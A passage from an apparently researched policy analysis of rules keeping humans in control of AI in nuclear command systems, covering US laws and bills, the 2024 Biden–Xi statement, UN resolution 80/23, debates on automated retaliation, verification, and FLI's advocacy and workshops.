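| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the Pentagon, which can waive or rewrite it | Requires human judgment over the use of weapons |
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act (2023) | None; Congress did not pass it | Would have barred AI from launching nuclear weapons |
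| Section 1638, defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Enacted, but only as a statement of policy | Opposes AI that compromises nuclear safeguards |
| Defence act for fiscal year 2026 | Binding | Requires assessments of major AI systems and notice to Congress of waivers |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Binds federal agencies | Orders a new directive; does not mention nuclear weapons |
| Senate committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 | None unless enacted | Would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate |

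Section 1638 is weaker than some readers have suggested. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes it as directing that nuclear weapons remain under "meaningful human control", but those words do not appear in the full text, which is reproduced in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The section contains no prohibition, penalty or duty to report. It opens with Congress's view that AI could make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. The following year's act appears not to have gone further, since the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists no provision on AI and nuclear launch.

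Congress is now discussing a ban. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, a Republican, sought one in 2023. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included one in its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. Congress was evidently still working on the act in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards.

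The ban would apply to the "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", the last step in the process. It would not obviously stop the president from receiving an AI summary that put the chance of an attack at 95%. The committee also left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that month.

Other parts of the draft come closer to what Chaudhry and Klein want. It would require operators to have monitoring data and a way to intervene, require the military to keep records of how systems select targets, and create a database of failures and near misses. But the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes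 a provision by Senator Mark Kelly that aims to keep humans in authority over lethal force. But responsibility does not guarantee control, because Congress could hold a commander responsible for a decision the commander had no means of checking.

These details matter more because the Pentagon now wants AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. If companies can't set limits by contract, the only limits left are the law and the military's own rules.

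### The case for automated retaliation

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two defence academics, argued that the United States should build an automated system to retaliate if its leaders could not. Asked about automation after their article appeared, Shanahan, then the Pentagon's AI chief, called nuclear command "the one area I pause". Ross Andersen, in his Atlantic article *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, rejects the proposal but accepts that it addresses a real problem. Missiles give a president far less warning than the hour or more that bombers allowed, and an enemy that could kill the president before an order went out might hope to escape retaliation.

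Automating nuclear launch may appeal to more leaders than Singer supposes. Andersen describes a crisis game by Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, which former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers, among others, have played 115 times. The players learn that a cyberweapon may cut the president off from the nuclear forces. In many games, some players wanted to automate the launch entirely, though they rarely specified how. The game is short and stressful by design, but leaders in a real crisis would face similar time pressure and stress.

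The Soviet Dead Hand, also called Perimeter, may have been more automatic than Schwartz and Horowitz suggest. They describe an officer making the final decision, but in Andersen's account, a machine activated in a crisis would look for flashes and radioactivity over Moscow if contact with the Kremlin failed, and then launch all remaining missiles. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still on combat duty.

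A reasonable safety argument for such a system is that a leader who is sure retaliation will follow even after their own death has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Perimeter, at least as Andersen describes it, also waited for signs of explosions, which are much harder to misread than a missile track.

The brief's reply would have to be that automation removes the last person who could notice an error, in a task with almost no relevant data. That is a good reply to Lowther and McGiffin's proposal to have AI make launch decisions, but a weaker one to a system that reacts only to detonations and leaves an officer in charge. Andersen's answer is better, that submarines would most likely survive a first strike anyway. The United States could plan for the loss of its president by arranging who takes over, without giving the decision to a machine.

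Schwartz and Horowitz found that automation makes nuclear threats more credible, a problem the brief does not answer. They do not recommend automation, and in the underlying study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), they say the finding holds only in "a limited set of circumstances". Still, Chaudhry and Klein treat loss of control as a danger that governments will want to avoid once they understand it. A government making this kind of threat would find the loss of control useful. Better tests and training would not change its mind, and an American ban would not bind it.

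### The dispute over first use

The proposal to renounce first strikes also has serious opponents. The United States has promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia, and the possibility of nuclear first use may deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack that those allies could not stop alone. If they lost confidence in that protection, some might build their own nuclear weapons. The Biden administration considered a no-first-use policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and rejected it as an unacceptable risk, citing the strategic damage rivals could do with non-nuclear weapons.

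Chaudhry and Klein argue that the promise would ease tensions and reduce misunderstandings, but they do not discuss allies or explain why a rival would believe it. A sceptic could say that a promise the United States can break in minutes will reassure nobody in a crisis but may alarm allies in peacetime. Supporters can answer that the promise would have a practical effect if the military changed its plans and exercises to match, though the brief does not ask for this.

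The promise would also do little to prevent a launch caused by a false warning at home, because the president would believe the other side had already attacked and would not think of the launch as a first strike.

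## The US–China statement and FLI's advocacy

No American law or promise can stop a rival from letting software make its nuclear decisions. The closest thing to a shared rule is one sentence that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House text in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). They also called for prudence in developing military AI.

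China had never said this before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul on military AI, 60 of about 100 governments had adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action". China did not sign it, and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* adds that the White House had already disclosed that China had refused to commit to limits. The Seoul text, as quoted by Fortune (2024), calls for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence, which China accepted, is narrower and mentions only the decision to use them. It is unclear whether China had objected to the Seoul wording or to the forum.

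Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that neither country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, and that human control was "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) calls the agreement the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI's national-security risks, but acknowledges that it may sound like an easy win.

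### The stages it leaves out

The statement is a political declaration, not a binding treaty, as RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out in October 2025. It also does not cover AI in other parts of NC3, where both countries have been exploring its use.

For China, the Lima sentence applies only to Xi's choice of whether to use nuclear weapons. If Chinese software monitoring satellite data reported an American launch, the sentence would not require a person to check the report. It also would not apply to a second program that predicted what the United States would do next and ranked China's possible replies.

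Herbert Lin (2025), a Stanford researcher on security and technology, describes much the same chain in *A Commonsense Approach to Understanding Costs and Benefits*. He imagines full automation from the satellites and radars to a confident recommendation for the leader. A human would technically still be in the loop, but would have only the information the AI supplied.

Lin also gives a reason to worry about the first link. In the 1979 false alarm, a training tape fed the American warning system the kind of data a real attack would produce. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified it as an attack, because the only way to spot the error was to look outside the data. This weakens the hope that better software would have caught the mistake, since the software would have needed some way to detect that a tape was running.

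In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That pledge is broader than the one the United States made with China.

| Stage | Lima statement (2024) | US, British and French pledge (2022) | Standard in the 2023 brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning: is the launch real? | Outside its scope | Arguably within it, as "informing" | Human control, with as little advanced AI as possible |
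| Decision support: what does it mean, and what are the options? | Outside its scope | Within it, if the software is "critical" | Human control by people who understand the software's criteria |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Within its scope | Within its scope | Human control with a real chance to say no |

The middle column is less certain than it looks because Lin finds it unclear whether "the loop" in such pledges includes the assessment of early-warning data.

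Chaudhry seems not to have published a comment on the Lima statement. It protects human involvement at the stage where he and Klein, writing a year earlier, thought it was least likely to help on its own. The statement still has some value by their standard, because they wanted the United States to lead on international norms, and Chaudhry had called for cooperation with strategic competitors only weeks before Lima. Both countries also publicly promise in it not to make nuclear threats credible by automating them, a tactic that Schwartz and Horowitz found effective in their survey.

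### The vote at the United Nations

A group of states without nuclear weapons tried to extend the rule to the whole command system. UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of all NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It urges the nuclear powers to publish policies on how they will ensure this, and to rule out systems that initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The preamble takes note of the Lima statement and urges other states to make similar ones.

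The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the other six among the opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against.

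Their reasons differed. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected in a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The preamble does mention benefits for verifying disarmament, but the three states presumably meant other benefits. According to Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves, and China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the text ignored risks outside NC3 and differences in how nuclear states manage and disclose their systems.

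None of these is an objection to human control itself. In the same explanation, on 31 October 2025, the three allies repeated their 2022 pledge, including the word "informing". President Trump was then nine months into his second term, so the broader pledge was still in place after the administration that first made it had left office. It is less clear whether it still holds after the June 2026 memorandum, which withdrew the earlier guidance on military AI.

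Another vote shows Washington's hostility to international rules on AI more clearly. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor in 2025, warning that it could lead to a "global governance regime".

Resolution 80/23 is not binding. Mennesson and Harjani think it is mainly valuable for giving states a standing forum to discuss the subject, since it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. They also note that nobody has yet settled what human control or oversight would mean in practice. In early December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons separately called for human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend the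 conference.

### Trump, Xi and the Brookings proposals

RSIS expected little from Washington and Beijing after Biden left office. Trump's AI Action Plan does not discuss nuclear command, and China's plan for global AI governance, published in July 2025, does not mention military uses. RSIS could not tell whether these omissions reflected neglect or deliberate ambiguity.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and scheduled a second meeting in Washington for late September. In *Nuclear Experts Offer China and US Solutions for AI Risks*, written a week before the Washington meeting, Wright (2026) mentions no renewal of the Lima commitment in Beijing and says Trump has shown no sign of feeling bound by earlier presidents' agreements. The joint explanation at the UN is some evidence against that claim about Trump, but it repeated a promise made with allies rather than the one made with China.

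Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for the two presidents that September, in *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to Wright, they want both countries to agree that only humans may decide to launch a cyberattack on the other's NC3 or critical infrastructure. They also propose red lines for military AI, rules on what meaningful human control means in practice, and a military hotline for reporting emergencies caused by AI errors or AI cyberattacks.

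The cyber proposal covers software that attacks a command system without a human order, which the Lima statement does not address. But a person could still order such an attack, and the victim might find it just as alarming. FLI had backed a stricter rule in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) calls for no cyberattacks on NC3 at all, whether a person or software decides to launch them.

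The proposed hotline is closer to the 2023 brief, which recommended better crisis communications with adversaries. A dedicated line could help most with artificial escalation. If one side's software raised an alert by mistake, an officer could call the other side before the other side's software responded, though the other side would still have to believe the call.

### Promises that nobody can inspect

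Lin's main objection is that no state could check whether another was keeping an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command. Past arms control covered things satellites could see, such as submarines under construction, missile silos and flight tests, but companies and laboratories develop AI indoors, mostly for civilian purposes. On-site inspectors would not help much, because they would need to see the code actually running on a computer, and a government could disguise what the code was for. Lin concludes that any such agreement would be "fundamentally unverifiable", and that states should not trust one enough to give up useful capabilities.

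This seems right about software, but some of the surrounding arrangements are easier to observe. A government can see whether the other side answers a hotline or has published a doctrine, even if it cannot see whether the other side follows that doctrine.

Supporters of declarations reply that a promise can help even without inspection. The Future of Life Institute's primer *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023) quotes the US National Security Commission on AI, which said that joint promises to leave nuclear launch to humans "would not be verifiable" but "could still be stabilizing". States that felt confident their rivals were not building risky command systems would have less reason to build their own.

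The commission called this a prisoner's dilemma, but its reasoning fits a different game. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, so confidence in the other side changes nothing. The argument works only if each side prefers restraint when the other is restrained too. An example with invented payoffs shows the difference. Let mutual restraint be worth 4 to each state, mutual automation 2, automating alone 3, and being the only one to hold back 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, then:

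value of restraint = 4p

value of automating = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is the better choice when p is above two-thirds, so a declaration that raised a government's confidence from 60% to 70% would change its choice, even without inspectors. If automating alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the value of automating becomes 2 + 3p. That is always more than 4p, the value of restraint, so no declaration can make restraint the better choice.

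Launch authority probably resembles the first case, because few governments seem to see an advantage in giving the launch decision to a computer. Lin says nobody has seriously proposed doing so, which is too strong given Lowther and McGiffin's article. Faster warning and better predictions of an enemy's behaviour look more like the second case, because a state that had them alone would expect to gain. If so, unverifiable promises are most likely to work for the stage the Lima statement already covers, and least likely for the stages it leaves out.

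For those stages, Lin puts more trust in each state's restraint over its own systems. Lin considers an application less risky if mistakes do little harm and people have time to review the output and check it against a known truth. The risk is also lower if operators can carry on without the AI and have an independent way to limit the damage when it fails. Software that predicts when a part will wear out meets most of these conditions, while software that judges an adversary's intent meets few. A government has its own reasons to apply such a test, whatever its rivals do.

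Lin welcomes informal talks among experts from the nuclear powers and the movement towards a common commitment on responsible military AI. FLI and Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, concede much of the objection. Their framework describes transparency about algorithms as perhaps "utopian" and leaves it to the distant future. For now, they propose adding AI terms to the glossary that the five permanent members of the Security Council already share, holding regular meetings of senior officers, and physically separating launch command from warning and decision-support systems. Shared definitions could help even states that distrust each other, because "human control" might mean a final signature to one government and a check at every stage to another.

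### From a film to the policy workshops

FLI began its public campaign on the subject with a short film, *Artificial Escalation*, released in July 2023. It is set in 2032, when the United States and China have put AI throughout their nuclear command systems to give commanders better intelligence and more time, but events still run out of control. An accompanying article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *‘Artificial Escalation’*, compares the danger to the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which competing trading algorithms drove prices down within an hour. It argues that people are most likely to lose control by giving it up willingly while believing they still have it. The film illustrates this idea well, but it is fiction and not evidence that this would happen.

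The primer came out the same month. FLI describes it as a review of the literature that does not reflect FLI's policy positions. One study it covers, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, found that AI might make nuclear communications more stable, but that most other uses in NC3 had an uncertain or destabilising effect. Many of the options the primer lists reappeared four months later in Chaudhry and Klein's brief, including meaningful human control, no first use, hotlines and research on automation bias. The brief did not include the primer's option of taking weapons off launch-on-warning alert.

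From 2022 to 2024, FLI also funded the Normandy P5 Initiative, a series of meetings among experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council. Strategic Foresight Group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy ran the talks, which were inspired by a 2019 peace manifesto by Nobel laureates and other thinkers. The last round took place in Geneva less than three weeks after the Lima meeting, and the February 2025 framework followed from it. The framework proposes a joint declaration by the five that would also cover decision support and communications. Its drafters thought this achievable because all five had made similar statements alone or in small groups. The UN vote later that year makes this look optimistic, though Russia's stated wish to settle the matter among nuclear powers first would suit a five-power process.

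In Washington, FLI funded the Federation of American Scientists' workshop of February 2025 and a larger one on 10 February 2026, which more than 60 people attended. The Federation's report on the second workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, appeared in March 2026. Participants again thought that the risk depends on how AI is used, and that it could be extreme in decision support. They were warier of early warning than the 2025 workshop had been, noting that AI that merges data from warning sites could make an accidental error more likely. One panellist argued that delay is useful because it gives diplomats time to calm a crisis.

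The participants thought testing was lagging behind the technology. Models can be very good at one task and unexpectedly poor at a similar one, so a general certificate is little guide to how a model will perform in a nuclear use. The Federation therefore recommends testing each use separately, with the people who will operate the system. Its policy options also include firm limits on AI in launch decisions. It would start with safer uses such as maintenance and require a new review before any tool moved into a more sensitive role. This safeguard against gradual spread is absent from the 2023 brief and is probably the report's most useful addition.

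The Federation's report recommends small international agreements that can grow, along with shared terms and regular expert talks. Participants doubted that anyone could copy the nuclear non-proliferation system for AI. Part of the difficulty, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment explains in a paper written for the meeting, is that inspectors can measure how much enriched uranium or plutonium a country has, but no comparable quantity identifies a dangerous AI system. The Federation presents all its policy options for discussion and does not claim that participants or FLI endorse them.

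Chaudhry's documented part in this sequence is the 2023 brief, written with Klein. The brief refers readers to the film and the primer, but the primer has no named author. Chaudhry's job includes grantmaking on AI and nuclear command, so Chaudhry could plausibly have had some role in the Federation's funding, but the acknowledgements in the March 2026 report do not mention Chaudhry.

The effect on governments is hard to show. The United States had promised human control in 2022, before the film or the brief, and the National Security Commission on AI had already urged it to seek the same promise from Russia and China. The Lima statement therefore had an official origin independent of FLI. Senator Ed Markey spoke at the 2026 workshop, but he had been trying to ban AI from nuclear launch since 2023. The evidence of influence on other analysts is stronger. Mennesson and Harjani, for example,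 link to both the FLI framework and the Federation's 2025 workshop report when they explain the risks behind the UN resolution.
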